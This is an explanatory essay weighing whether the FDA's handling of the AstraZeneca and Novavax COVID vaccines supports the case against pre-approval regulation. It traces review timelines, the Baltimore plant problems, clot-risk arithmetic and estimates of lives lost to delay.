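# The AstraZeneca and Novavax COVID vaccines in the United States as an argument against pre-approval regulation

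## How the United States permits a vaccine in an emergency, and why critics call it too slow

By early 2021 Britain and the European Union were giving people a COVID vaccine from AstraZeneca that the United States never authorized. Another vaccine, from Novavax, was already in use abroad when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in July 2022. Critics treat both cases as evidence against pre-approval regulation, the rule that nobody may release a product until a government body has reviewed the evidence and approved the product. They argue that such a regulator is slow and that delays during a pandemic cost lives.

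### The legal standard

A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States ordinarily needs a full licence, which it seeks through a Biologics License Application. The FDA's *Licensure and Emergency Use Authorization of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021) explains that the company must show that the vaccine is "safe, pure and potent" and that the factory meets standards that will keep it so. The process is slow even after the trials end, with a median review time of 12 months for the 21 new vaccines that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 (Lythgoe and Middleton, *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*, 2021).

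In a declared emergency the FDA can instead issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), a temporary permission for an unlicensed product. The health secretary made the declaration for COVID treatments and vaccines in March 2020. Four main conditions then apply:

- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe, on all the evidence available, that the product may be effective.
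- Its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Emergency authorization differs from a full licence mainly in requiring only that a vaccine "may be effective". Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in November 2020 that this standard requires less certainty than licensing does. RAPS, a trade publication on regulation, reported an FDA official as saying that the last condition need not exclude other vaccines once one had a licence, because the licensed vaccine might be in short supply.

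The FDA then set a much higher standard for vaccines than the statute's wording, because millions of healthy people would take them. Its October 2020 guidance called for at least one well-designed phase 3 trial (the last and largest stage of human testing) with "clear and compelling" results. Doran Fink (2020) presented the specific thresholds to the agency's outside advisers in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*. The vaccine had to cut infection or disease by at least 50% compared with a placebo, with the lower end of the margin of error above 30%. At least half the participants needed two months of follow-up after their last dose, whereas a licence usually requires six months of safety data.

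Much of what critics object to came from the FDA's own reading of a flexible law, including the two-month rule, which Congress had not written.

### From trial to decision

The Pfizer vaccine was the first to go through the whole sequence. More than 43,000 people in its phase 3 trial were randomly assigned to get the vaccine or a placebo. In such a trial, independent experts on a safety monitoring board review the data at a point fixed in advance and inform the manufacturer. Neither the company nor the FDA sees the results as they come in. On 9 November 2020 Pfizer announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective in an interim analysis.

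Pfizer filed its request on 20 November. FDA staff checked the integrity of the clinical data, verified Pfizer's analyses and ran their own, reviewed the manufacturing records, and repeatedly sent the company questions. On 10 December the advisory committee, a panel of outside scientists, debated the vaccine in public and voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA, which usually follows the committee's votes but is not bound by them, authorized the vaccine the next day.

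Emergency authorization was fast partly because it left out some steps. The FDA did not have to inspect the factories before it authorized the first three vaccines, according to FDAnews' *GAO Report Critiques FDA’s COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Oversight*.

The FDA can authorize a vaccine for emergency use only if someone requests it. The agency's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines Explained* says that manufacturers decide "whether and when" to file a request. Citeline's *US FDA Wastes No Time In COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Reviews* also mentions requests from government bodies, but that option probably matters little for a new vaccine, since the manufacturer holds the trial data and production records.

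### How long the first three took

| Vaccine | Request filed | Committee met | FDA authorized | FDA review | EU review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 20 Nov 2020 | 10 Dec 2020 | 11 Dec 2020 | 21 days | 21 days |
| Moderna | 30 Nov 2020 | 17 Dec 2020 | 18 Dec 2020 | 18 days | 37 days |
| Johnson & Johnson | 4 Feb 2021 | 26 Feb 2021 | 27 Feb 2021 | 23 days | 23 days |

The filing dates and review times come from Lythgoe and Middleton, though another account has Johnson & Johnson filing a day earlier. Measured by review time, the FDA was at least as fast as its European counterpart and roughly 17 times faster than it had typically been in the previous decade.

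Counting from the filing date makes the FDA look faster than it was, though. *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* traces the late start of Pfizer's American review to FDA advice that companies not apply until half their participants had the two months of follow-up. Pfizer filed 11 days after its announcement and received authorization 32 days after it. Britain approved the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the United States. The three-week American review, carried out under national attention, was close to the FDA's fastest, and that pace did not last. *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency*, which covers COVID medicines with an American EUA up to July 2023, found a median review of 64.5 days in the United States and 14 in Britain.

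### The argument from blame

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying a beneficial one (a false rejection). Either error can kill people. The victims of a false approval can be identified, and they have doctors and lawyers, but someone who dies because a vaccine was delayed looks like any other victim of the disease. Reason's *The COVID Reckoning Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) quotes the economist Milton Friedman's 1999 description of the result: "The pressure on the FDA is always to be late in approving."

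Suppose that waiting another week for data saves *h* lives on average, by exposing harmful vaccines before release, but also leads to *d* deaths among people who would otherwise have had a good vaccine sooner. A regulator that counted both would stop waiting once *h* fell below *d*. In a pandemic, *d* is large, and *h* shrinks as data accumulate. But if Congress and the newspapers punish the regulator only for deaths from harmful vaccines, it will keep waiting until *h* is close to zero.

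Extra weeks of follow-up also do little to reveal very rare harms. The largest of the COVID trials gave the vaccine to about 22,000 people. If a side effect strikes one person in 100,000, a group that size has roughly a one-in-five chance of including even a single case, however long researchers watch. The side effect would become apparent only after far more people had received the vaccine.

The economist John Cochrane (2021), in *Adumbrations of FDA*, argues at length that the FDA is too slow, mostly by quoting the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Both think the job rewards caution, and neither thinks FDA staff are stupid or callous. Their leading example is from early 2020, when the FDA kept laboratories from using COVID tests that they had ready. The head of an association of public laboratories pleaded for permission, and the head of the FDA answered that false results could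 harm public health. They could, but the answer leaves out the infections that spread while nobody was testing. Cochrane adds that some medicines never get developed because approval costs so much. Reason puts research and development at about $100 million per drug in 1975 and $1.3 billion by 2005, but those figures don't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

The dispute continued years later. In an internal email, Vinay Prasad, then the country's top vaccine regulator, announced stricter rules, citing his team's conclusion that COVID vaccines had contributed to the deaths of at least ten children. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* argues that this number is meaningless unless compared with how many people the vaccines saved and how many died waiting for approval.

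The first winter of vaccination fits the theory better than the FDA's speed might suggest. COVID made delay visible. Deaths were on the news every night, and by February 2021 KFF Health News' *Why AstraZeneca and J&J’s Vaccines, In Use Elsewhere, Are Still on Hold* was quoting physicians who blamed the agency for its pace. If regulators respond to blame, they should hurry when delay starts to attract it, and the median review did fall from 12 months to three weeks. Alexander thinks the FDA would not have granted the EUAs without political pressure. But this also means that a pre-approval rule does not determine how quickly the regulator applies it. The theory also predicts only the direction of the error, so it cannot show that any particular delay was too long or that the regulator caused it.

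### Mowshowitz's COVID posts

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer in New York with no medical credentials, applied this way of thinking to the pandemic in weekly posts on his blog. He reposted them to LessWrong, a forum devoted to careful reasoning, and in December 2020 its moderators made an exception to their usual rules to give the series more prominence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My vaccine crackpottery*, counted him among the people whose early warnings about the virus had held up well. The series ended in February 2023, when Mowshowitz turned to AI.

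A typical instalment starts with tables of deaths and test results by region, a prediction for the coming week and an assessment of the previous week's prediction, followed by news and policy commentary. In the post of 3 December 2020, he reported that he had forecast the share of positive tests exactly (12.8%) but badly overestimated reported deaths. He also noted that Britain had already approved the Pfizer vaccine and expected the United States to follow in seven days, though it took eight.

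He objected to the order of the steps as much as to the standards. The company applies, and the FDA schedules a meeting for some weeks later, only after researchers have gathered and analysed the data and everyone agrees that the vaccine works. By late January 2021, approving the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines was first on his list of what the new administration should do, ahead of paying for more manufacturing. He also thought that much of what officials and the public did during the pandemic made more sense as an effort to avoid blame for "risk" than to keep people from getting sick.

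The complaint about delay is forceful because so many people were dying. The regional figures in the December post add up to 10,123 reported deaths in a single week, and Mowshowitz believed that the Thanksgiving holiday had held the count down. A week's delay in permitting a vaccine would have caused fewer deaths than that, because early doses were scarce and protection takes a couple of weeks to develop. Mowshowitz made a similar allowance when he wrote about Johnson & Johnson. If the company kept producing at full speed while it waited, most of the delay in vaccinations could be made up once permission came. A delay does the most harm when it also holds back production, or when the vaccine never arrives.

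### The case for waiting

Defenders of pre-approval usually begin with thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA declined to approve around 1960. Thousands of women in Europe and Canada who took it while pregnant gave birth to children with severe defects. Even an opinion piece in Fortune (2021) that accused the FDA of needless delay over AstraZeneca conceded that the caution over thalidomide had been warranted, though it argued that the episode made the agency's culture lastingly averse to risk. Thalidomide shows that approving a harmful drug can do terrible damage, which may surface only months after people take it. But people remember the case because the FDA kept a harmful drug off the market, and it doesn't show how many good drugs the same process has kept out.

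The FDA had a more specific defence for the COVID vaccines. In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, Krause and Gruber (2020), two of its vaccine officials, pointed out that harms plausibly linked to vaccination generally begin within six weeks of a dose, so two months of follow-up leaves time to detect and investigate them. The second month would also begin to show whether protection was fading. They called two months the shortest period that could give some confidence on that point, and noted that the World Health Organization had proposed three.

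The FDA issued its guidance four weeks before a presidential election, amid reports that the White House had blocked it, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). The rule can be seen as bureaucratic delay or as protection against a vaccine approved to suit a campaign.

Pre-approval also gives companies a reason to run good trials. If a manufacturer could sell a vaccine on promising early results, it would have little reason to pay for a placebo-controlled study of 43,000 people, and volunteers would have little reason to risk getting the placebo. An FDA official and outside groups told GAO that even an EUA can cause a trial to lose participants. Within weeks of the emergency's start, the FDA made the opposite mistake from the one its critics describe and authorized drugs too soon. In March 2020 it allowed the malaria drugs chloroquine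 and hydroxychloroquine to be used for hospitalized COVID patients without citing any clinical trial data. In June, after a randomized trial and reports of heart problems, it concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work and revoked the authorization.

The last part of the defence, public trust, is the hardest to test. Krause and Gruber warned that cutting the follow-up short could destroy the scientific credibility of any authorization. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's December post argued that a day's delay was then causing a few hundred infections at most, and that a vaccine that looked rushed would cause more than that because people would refuse it. Cochrane doubts that regulators can manage public confidence at all. When they paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in 2021 to investigate a side effect, he argues, people concluded that the vaccine was dangerous rather than admiring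 the regulators' vigilance. Neither Cochrane nor Krause and Gruber cite a survey to support these claims.

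## The AstraZeneca vaccine, which the United States never authorized

In April 2020 Oxford University and its partner AstraZeneca seemed to be ahead of every other COVID vaccine developer, according to BioSpace's later article *AstraZeneca May Abandon US Regulatory Efforts for COVID-19 Vaccine*. The US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses that May. Two and a half years later AstraZeneca gave up on the American market, and the FDA had never ruled on the vaccine.

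### The trials

In early September 2020 AstraZeneca halted its trials because a volunteer had an unexplained illness. *AZD1222 FDA Approval Status* lists headlines dating the halt to 9 September and a restart to 14 September, but that restart was in Britain. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, about six weeks longer. If everything afterwards had happened six weeks earlier, the American results would have arrived in early February 2021 instead of late March. The hold is the part of the delay most clearly caused by an FDA decision, but it got much less attention than the later argument about authorization.

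AstraZeneca announced its first results on 23 November 2020, but a dosing error made them confusing. Some British volunteers had received a half dose followed by a full one. The vaccine appeared 90% effective in that group, compared with 62% in people who got two full doses as planned. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, so age may explain part of the gap.

Britain authorized the vaccine on 30 December 2020 and the European Union on 29 January 2021, without waiting for the American trial. Germany and France thought there was too little evidence about older people and at first gave it only to younger ones. It later turned out that the vaccine was better suited to older people than to younger ones.

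The American trial had 32,449 participants. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease and 100% effective against severe disease, though the second figure was based on only five cases, all in the placebo group. Late that day the trial's safety monitoring board complained privately to the company and to US health agencies that the figures relied on outdated data. The board had already told AstraZeneca to use a lower estimate. On 23 March one of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, made the complaint public, and on 25 March the company revised the 79% figure to 76%. AstraZeneca lost a good deal of trust by announcing the higher figure, even though the lower one was still far above the FDA's 50% threshold and would not have hurt the company with the regulator.

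### What AstraZeneca filed

AstraZeneca had planned to ask for emergency authorization by mid-April. By late April, according to Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca’s COVID Vaccine US Filing Is Delayed*, 31 days had passed since it announced its results, longer than the FDA had taken to authorize any of the first three vaccines. In July the chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the company would seek a full licence in the autumn instead, because "there's no emergency need anymore". It had not yet held its pre-application meeting with the FDA, according to Ring and Edwards (2021) in *AstraZeneca aims to finally gain FDA approval of its COVID vaccine*. In March 2022 another executive said the company might give up if it was "banging its head against a brick wall indefinitely".

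AstraZeneca gave up on US approval in November 2022. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca withdraws US COVID vaccine application, shifts focus to antibody treatments* reported that Soriot had withdrawn an application, while Buntz (2022), in *AstraZeneca abandons plans to launch Vaxzevria COVID-19 vaccine in U.S*, wrote that the company had withdrawn "regulatory paperwork". But AstraZeneca's *YTD and Q3 2022 results* (2022) said that it "will not submit" an application for a full licence because the country already had the vaccines it needed.

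The company's version is consistent with the other records. Peter Marks (2021), the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, wrote in *Disposition of AstraZeneca (AZ) AZD1222 Drug Substance (DS) Lots* in August 2021 that AstraZeneca had submitted neither an EUA request nor a licence application. BioSpace reported in March 2022 that the company still had not requested an EUA. AstraZeneca did have an investigational file with the FDA, which a company needs before it can test a product on people. Soriot may have meant that file, or a licence application still in preparation. *AstraZeneca drops plans for Covid jab approval in US*, in The Irish Times, reports his complaint that the application had become "very large". These records contain no sign that the company ever asked for permission to distribute the vaccine.

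The FDA authorized Novavax's vaccine for emergency use in July 2022, after fully licensing Pfizer's and Moderna's. Fierce Pharma was therefore wrong to write that those licences had closed the emergency route to everyone else.

### Whether the FDA told the company not to apply

On 4 February 2021, Mowshowitz argued that unless AstraZeneca was committing outright fraud, the data showed that the vaccine was safe and effective, and that each day without approval caused needless deaths. He thought the objections came down to the trial participants not being American and to annoyance at the company's earlier mistakes. He believed that tens of millions of doses were sitting in Baltimore. AstraZeneca had not applied for approval, he wrote, "because it has been told not to do so", and the government could approve the vaccine without an application anyway.

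A reader asked Mowshowitz how he knew. He answered that this was how the process worked, that such things leak, and that the company had heard the FDA would not approve the vaccine without American data. He said he had no links to hand, and he gave no document or named source for the claim, which he was repeating from his own post.

A weaker claim has decent support, which is that an application in February 2021 would probably have failed and that AstraZeneca probably knew it, perhaps because FDA staff had said so. The company said that month that it needed to finish its American trial before applying, and KFF Health News reported that AstraZeneca knew the FDA would not simply accept results from abroad. Discouraging an application can delay a vaccine as much as a rejection can, and it leaves no decision for anyone to criticize.

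But this explains the missing application only until late March 2021, when AstraZeneca got the American data it had been waiting for. It still didn't file in the next 19 months. An unnamed US official said in 2022 that "Astra is not going to get approved here - we don't need it," but the company had said almost a year earlier that it would file within weeks. The FDA seems mostly responsible for the delay up to March 2021, and AstraZeneca for most of the delay after that.

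### The doses in Baltimore

Mowshowitz was at least as hard on AstraZeneca as the FDA's defenders were. On 25 March he wrote that the company deserved a fine big enough to move its share price. He still wanted the vaccine approved, because the difference between 79% and 76% efficacy was irrelevant to whether it worked. But he had begun to doubt that it would help much in the United States. He thought it might make sense to send all the doses abroad if the application and review were going to take many more weeks.

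A week earlier he had called the government's decision to keep tens of millions of unused doses the most harmful act in the whole affair. Wingrove (2021), in *U.S. vaccination program to get boost from AstraZeneca stockpile*, reported that the company expected to have 30 million doses ready when the FDA authorized the vaccine, and to make another 15 to 25 million a month.

The Baltimore plant that made the doses belonged to a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, which also made Johnson & Johnson's vaccine there. Regulators halted production at the plant in April after AstraZeneca material was found in the Johnson & Johnson product, according to Deccan Herald's *FDA to allow export of certain lots of AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine*. Redfearn, in *FDA Details GMP Issues at Emergent’s Bayview Plant*, put the Johnson & Johnson doses lost to contamination concerns at 75 million. Later in April the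 White House promised to give away up to 60 million AstraZeneca doses, but said that none could ship yet and that about 10 million were waiting for an FDA quality review.

Marks listed several failures in the plant's AstraZeneca production. The plant had rejected or abandoned several batches since July 2020, some because of microbial contamination. Workers had released raw materials without testing them and used equipment before anyone had shown that it worked properly. He still judged three batches fit for export because tests of the product itself had good results. The plant had finished making the active ingredient for all three by the end of November 2020, and he cleared them in August 2021, but not for use in the United States. The FDA cleared four more batches in February 2022 and expected to make no further decisions about the rest, according to Sharma (2022), in *USFDA to allow export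 of AstraZeneca COVID vaccine lots*.

Even if the FDA had authorized the vaccine in February 2021, Americans would not have received tens of millions of good doses that month. The FDA could authorize a vaccine for emergency use without inspecting the factory, so early authorization might have released doses from a badly run plant before anyone had checked them. But at least three batches were fine, and people went without them for months.

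Holding the doses back from other countries was a separate decision. American law lets companies export a vaccine that the FDA has not approved if, for example, the European Union has authorized it and the factory meets manufacturing standards. The White House could have pushed for a faster quality review and shipped the doses that passed. In March it agreed to send 4 million doses abroad.

Defenders of the FDA could also point to the other vaccines, but these were a poor reason to wait in February, when people were queuing for appointments and thousands were dying every day. President Biden announced in early March that the country would have enough vaccine for every adult by the end of May, so by the summer AstraZeneca had a good reason not to seek authorization.

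### Yglesias and the Swiss

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring in February 2021, also wanted the vaccine authorized but didn't blame the FDA's staff, who were following the legal procedure as civil servants should. That procedure is based on the assumptions that companies will push hard for approval and that a few months' delay matters little because disease is always present. Neither assumption held in the pandemic, and AstraZeneca had little to gain from hurrying because the government had already bought the doses. Yglesias thought it was the president's job to recognize that the normal process didn't suit the emergency and, if necessary, to appoint an FDA commissioner who would authorize the vaccine on the existing data.

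The point about incentives holds up well. AstraZeneca sold the vaccine at cost and took in almost $1.2 billion from it in the first half of 2021, while Pfizer expected $33.5 billion from its vaccine that year, according to Ring and Edwards. A company with Pfizer's prospects would probably have found a way to file for authorization. His remedy, having the president overrule the regulator, is harder to accept because a president could also do that for a bad vaccine, and the FDA had resisted that kind of pressure the previous autumn.

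Switzerland never authorized the vaccine either, which makes the outcome harder to treat as peculiar to the United States. AstraZeneca applied there in October 2020. In February 2021 the Swiss regulator found the data on safety, efficacy and quality insufficient and asked for new studies (Swissmedic, 2021). The company withdrew the application that November because the regulator wanted to limit the vaccine to people over 50, according to AP (2021). So a regulator outside both the FDA and the EU had the application for a year and still had not approved it. The Swiss may also have been too cautious, but their proposed age limit was close to what the evidence on clots supported by then.

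### The clot calculation

In mid-March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and several other European countries suspended the vaccine after reports of blood clots. Mowshowitz responded on 18 March with a calculation meant to hold even if he was wrong about the cause. He assumed that the vaccine had caused all 39 clot cases among 9.7 million doses and that every patient had died. He put that at one death in 300,000 doses, or about a thousand deaths if the whole United States got the vaccine. COVID was killing about a thousand Americans a day, so the worst case was no worse than delaying vaccination by one day.

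The correct result of the division is one death per 250,000 people, or about 1,300 deaths in a population of 330 million. That equals a day and a third of COVID deaths, so the argument still holds by a wide margin.

Mowshowitz also wrote, wrongly, that the vaccine "does not cause blood clots". Doctors soon identified vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia (VITT), a disorder in which the vaccine provokes antibodies that activate platelets, causing clots while the platelet count falls. Mowshowitz had compared the total number of clots with the normal rate and found nothing unusual. He dismissed the search for an excess of one particular kind of clot as p-hacking, which means testing so many combinations that something is bound to look significant.

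That suspicion was reasonable, but the gap between observed and expected cases was too large to support it. Just after he published, the European Medicines Agency reported 12 cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among recently vaccinated people under 50, when it would have expected 1.35. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about once in 45 million tries. The agency admitted that the expected number was uncertain, partly because COVID itself causes clots, but the true number would have had to be several times higher for 12 cases to be unremarkable.

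British regulators later counted about 21 cases of VITT per million first doses in people aged 18 to 49, and about 11 per million in people 50 and over. Roughly 18% of the patients died. If the death rate was the same at all ages, the vaccine killed about one in 265,000 recipients in the younger group and one in 500,000 in the older. The rate Mowshowitz had offered as an absurdly pessimistic assumption was about right for adults under 50.

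To make the comparison by age, suppose that adults under 50 accounted for 5% of the thousand daily COVID deaths, roughly their actual share.

| Age | VITT deaths per million first doses | COVID deaths per million people per day, mid-March 2021 | Days of COVID risk equal to the vaccine's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–49 | 3.8 | 0.36 | about 10 |
| 50 and over | 2.0 | 8.1 | about a quarter of a day |

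For people over 50 the conclusion holds by a very wide margin. For younger adults it holds if the alternative is months without a vaccine, but it is weak if they can get Pfizer's or Moderna's within a few weeks, and for some of them it fails. A German commenter estimated that the vaccine killed one in 250,000 women aged 20 to 40 who received it, while COVID had so far killed one in 800,000 healthy women of that age in Germany. The vaccine estimate rested on about two deaths and a guess at the number of doses, but it was close to the later British rate. Mowshowitz replied that clots are a disease of ageing, so the young had even less to fear. In fact, the risk of VITT was higher in younger people.

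This also undermines Yglesias's plan to keep the other vaccines for older people and offer AstraZeneca's to everyone else, though nobody could have known that in February. Britain, which had kept vaccinating throughout, began steering people under 30 to other vaccines in April and people under 40 in May.

### What earlier authorization could have saved

If AstraZeneca had applied promptly and the FDA had authorized the vaccine in early February 2021 on the foreign data, the deaths prevented could be estimated by multiplying four numbers: the people vaccinated earlier, the days of protection each would gain, their daily risk of dying of COVID, and the share of deaths that the vaccine prevents. A thousand deaths a day among about 255 million adults is a daily risk of about 4 per million.

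| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People vaccinated earlier | 5 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Days of protection gained | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| COVID deaths per million per day | 2.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Share of deaths prevented | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| COVID deaths prevented | about 260 | about 1,400 | about 10,000 |
| Deaths from VITT | 10–20 | 20–40 | 60–120 |

The low case assumes that 5 million people, mostly younger ones, get two doses each. The middle case spreads the 10 million doses that were nearly ready in April over as many people as possible. The high case assumes that AstraZeneca delivers all 30 million doses it promised, that all of them are usable, and that many go to older people who were still waiting. None of the cases includes the infections prevented because vaccinated people pass the virus on less, which could raise the totals considerably. They also leave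 out people who might have refused any vaccine after hearing about the clots, which would lower the totals.

A figure near the middle of the range seems most likely, mainly because of the trouble in Baltimore. If the FDA had insisted on American data but lifted its hold on the trial as quickly as the British did, authorization might have come in early or mid-March, and the number of lives saved would be closer to the low estimate. The same doses would probably have saved more people in countries that had almost no vaccine that spring.

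## The Novavax vaccine, authorized in July 2022

Unlike AstraZeneca, Novavax asked the FDA to authorize its vaccine and got an answer, so we can measure how long the company and the agency each took. The Maryland company announced the results of its American trial on 14 June 2021, and the FDA authorized the vaccine 394 days later, on 13 July 2022. Novavax took 231 of those days to submit its request, and the FDA reviewed it for the remaining 163.

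### The vaccine and its trials

The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the coronavirus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to recognize the protein. Novavax's vaccine contains the protein itself, which the company grows in insect cells and mixes with an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the immune response.

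Protein vaccines had been used for decades, against hepatitis B for example, and Novavax hoped this would win over people who distrusted mRNA. Marquardt (2022), in *The weird case of Novavax’s falling stock price*, described fans who had posted online for months that they were putting off vaccination until they could get the Novavax vaccine.

The first large trial, in Britain, had more than 15,000 participants. In January 2021 Novavax announced that the vaccine was 89.3% effective overall and 85.6% effective against the new variant causing half the cases there (Hoecklin, 2021, *Novavax’s COVID Vaccine Shows High Efficacy In Trials*). Novavax (2022) reported a final figure of 89.7% when it applied to the FDA.

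The second trial enrolled almost 30,000 people in the United States and Mexico and gave the vaccine to two people for every one who got a placebo. The FDA (2022) counted 17 cases of COVID among about 17,200 vaccinated people and 79 among about 8,300 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 90.4%. All 13 moderate or severe cases were in the placebo group. The efficacy was far above the FDA's 50% threshold, but the data came from before the delta and omicron variants, so they became a weaker guide to how well the vaccine would protect people as its release was delayed.

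### Where the 394 days went

| Stage | From | To | Days | Mainly responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial results to request | 14 June 2021 | 31 January 2022 | 231 | Novavax |
| Request to advisory vote | 31 January 2022 | 7 June 2022 | 127 | FDA |
| Vote to authorization | 7 June 2022 | 13 July 2022 | 36 | Both |

*Despite strong efficacy data, Novavax lacks EUA momentum* (Landenberger, 2021) reported that Novavax first planned to file in the second quarter of 2021, then in the third, then in the fourth. It missed all three dates. The company had started from a weak position. KFF Health News' *Novavax’s Effort to Vaccinate the World* recounts that another of its vaccines failed in a late-stage trial a year before the pandemic, and that the company then cut staff and sold all its manufacturing operations. It therefore depended on contractors.

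In August 2021 Novavax's chief executive, Stanley Erck, told investors that the company was still validating its analytical methods, the laboratory tests that establish what is in each batch. He also said that quality problems had stopped production at a contractor's plant in Texas (Stanton, 2021, *Novavax*). That month the US government, which had promised Novavax up to $1.75 billion, told the company it would not pay for any more American production until Novavax had agreed on the tests with the FDA.

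Some of those 231 days could be blamed on the FDA, since Novavax was trying to get its tests to meet the agency's standards. By August it had applied in India, Indonesia and the Philippines, according to CHEManager's *Novavax Again Delays EUA Filing with FDA* (2021). But it was also postponing applications to some other regulators, and the European Union did not authorize the vaccine until 20 December 2021, 189 days after the American results. Problems with testing and production would have delayed the company under any regulator that checked the vaccine's contents.

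The next 127 days are harder to excuse. The FDA took about three weeks to review each of the first three vaccines, from request to authorization, and nearly eight times as long to review Novavax's. Novavax had also sent the agency the last of its data on 31 December, a month before the formal request, according to WHYY's *Novavax files data with FDA to support COVID vaccine* (2021). In mid-March the FDA still had not scheduled an advisory meeting, and Marquardt could find no explanation. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, accused the FDA that week of "slow walking" a vaccine that every other major regulator had authorized. Americans waited 205 days longer than Europeans for authorization, and the FDA's review took up 163 of those days.

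On 7 June the advisory committee voted 21 to 0 in favour, but the FDA took 36 days to authorize the vaccine. It had authorized each of the first three vaccines the day after its committee voted, according to Endpoints News' *Unlike 1-day VRBPAC-to-EUA timeline of peers*. Novavax was partly to blame for the delay. The company had told the FDA about changes to its manufacturing process only four days before the vote, according to Formulary Watch's *FDA Grants EUA for Novavax COVID-19 Vaccine*.

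### Why the factory mattered

Manufacturers make mRNA with enzymes rather than living cells, but Novavax has to grow insect cells, get them to produce the spike protein, and then purify it. Small changes at any of these steps can affect how much protein a dose contains and whether the protein has the right shape. The trial results therefore apply to a new factory's vaccine only if it matches what the volunteers received.

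Novavax had moved production several times, and *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Wolfgang, 2025) lists the sites. Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, the contractor behind the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson contamination, made the doses for the early trials. For the phase 3 trials, a plant in North Carolina made the protein and another in Michigan filled the vials. The Serum Institute of India made the doses for the American public. The FDA could not compare two of the earlier processes but accepted the change, according to Citeline's *Novavax’s Vaccine Switched Manufacturing Facilities Multiple Times Prior To EUA*.

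The FDA had good reason to look closely at manufacturing, but that does not explain why it took more than five months to authorize the vaccine. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also grows in living cells, and the FDA authorized it in 23 days, probably because the need was more urgent. In February 2021 people were queuing for any vaccine. By mid-March 2022, 76.7% of Americans had received at least one dose, and anyone who wanted another could easily get it.

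The delay probably cost few lives. Germany had more than 10 million unvaccinated adults, but people there took only about 38,000 doses of the Novavax vaccine in the first two and a half weeks. The same share of the roughly 77 million Americans who had not had a single dose would be about 300,000 people. If a three-week review had protected them 142 days sooner, COVID was killing five in a million of them each day, and the vaccine prevented 80% of those deaths, the faster review would have saved about 170 lives, roughly an eighth of the middle estimate for AstraZeneca. This figure could be too low, because more people might have taken the vaccine over time, or too high, because the 77 million include children too young for it.

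### Mowshowitz's complaint

Mowshowitz wrote little about Novavax. In his post of 25 March 2021, he said the company seemed to have a vaccine that was proven safe and effective. According to an article he had found from early March, the vaccine was on track to ship in June, and he complained that the writer didn't seem to notice that this was a problem.

He didn't say whose fault it was. Elsewhere in the post he complained that a contractor for Johnson & Johnson had needed its own authorization, which had held back millions of doses. He concluded that FDA red tape was delaying production far more than the authorization dates suggested. That is probably the best argument for blaming part of Novavax's 231 days on the regulator. Erck said in August 2021 that the company had stockpiled doses, so earlier permission might have released some of them, but Novavax had not finished validating the tests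 that would show what those doses contained.

### The fight over the full licence

Novavax applied for a full licence in July 2023, withdrew the application the next month and applied again in the spring of 2024. The FDA was due to decide by 1 April 2025. Its review team recommended approving the vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over, but the deadline passed without a decision.

Sara Brenner, the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, had put the approval on hold at the last minute, according to BioCentury's *Makary facing key test* (2025). A health department spokesman told BioPharma Dive that reports of senior officials intervening were "false and inaccurate". But the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., soon gave a policy reason for the delay, saying that vaccines with a single antigen (one component of the virus for the immune system to target) don't work against respiratory viruses.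 CIDRAP's *More FDA uncertainty roils full approval for Novavax COVID vaccine* noted that he had no evidence for this claim.

In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the FDA wanted another randomized trial, which could cost tens of millions of dollars. Marty Makary, the new FDA commissioner, defended the demand. He wrote that Novavax was trying to introduce a new product based on a 2021 study of a different one, and that "New products require new clinical studies."

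In 2021 Makary, then a surgeon at Johns Hopkins University, had urged the FDA to authorize AstraZeneca's vaccine. He had also said that Novavax's might be "the best COVID vaccine to date", as Phil Krause and Luciana Borio recalled in BioCentury's *Safeguarding sound decision-making at FDA* (2025). His positions in 2021 and 2025 may be consistent. In early 2021 thousands of Americans were dying every day and most had no immunity, whereas by 2025 nearly everyone had been infected, vaccinated or both. It can make sense to accept thinner evidence in the first situation.

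His "new product" argument was weak, though. The updated vaccine had the same ingredients as the original except for the spike protein's strain, and the FDA had until then accepted such updates on evidence of immune response.

The FDA approved the vaccine on 16 May 2025, 45 days late, but only for people aged 65 and over and for those aged 12 to 64 with a high-risk condition. Vinay Prasad, the new head of the vaccine centre, overruled the reviewers and made a better case than Makary had. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) argued that the share of infections that end in death had fallen about tenfold, so even rare side effects might now outweigh the benefit to healthy younger people. He also distrusted the observational studies of boosters, because people who choose to get boosters tend to be healthier already. Novavax agreed to run a placebo-controlled trial after approval,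 in people aged 50 to 64 without risk factors.

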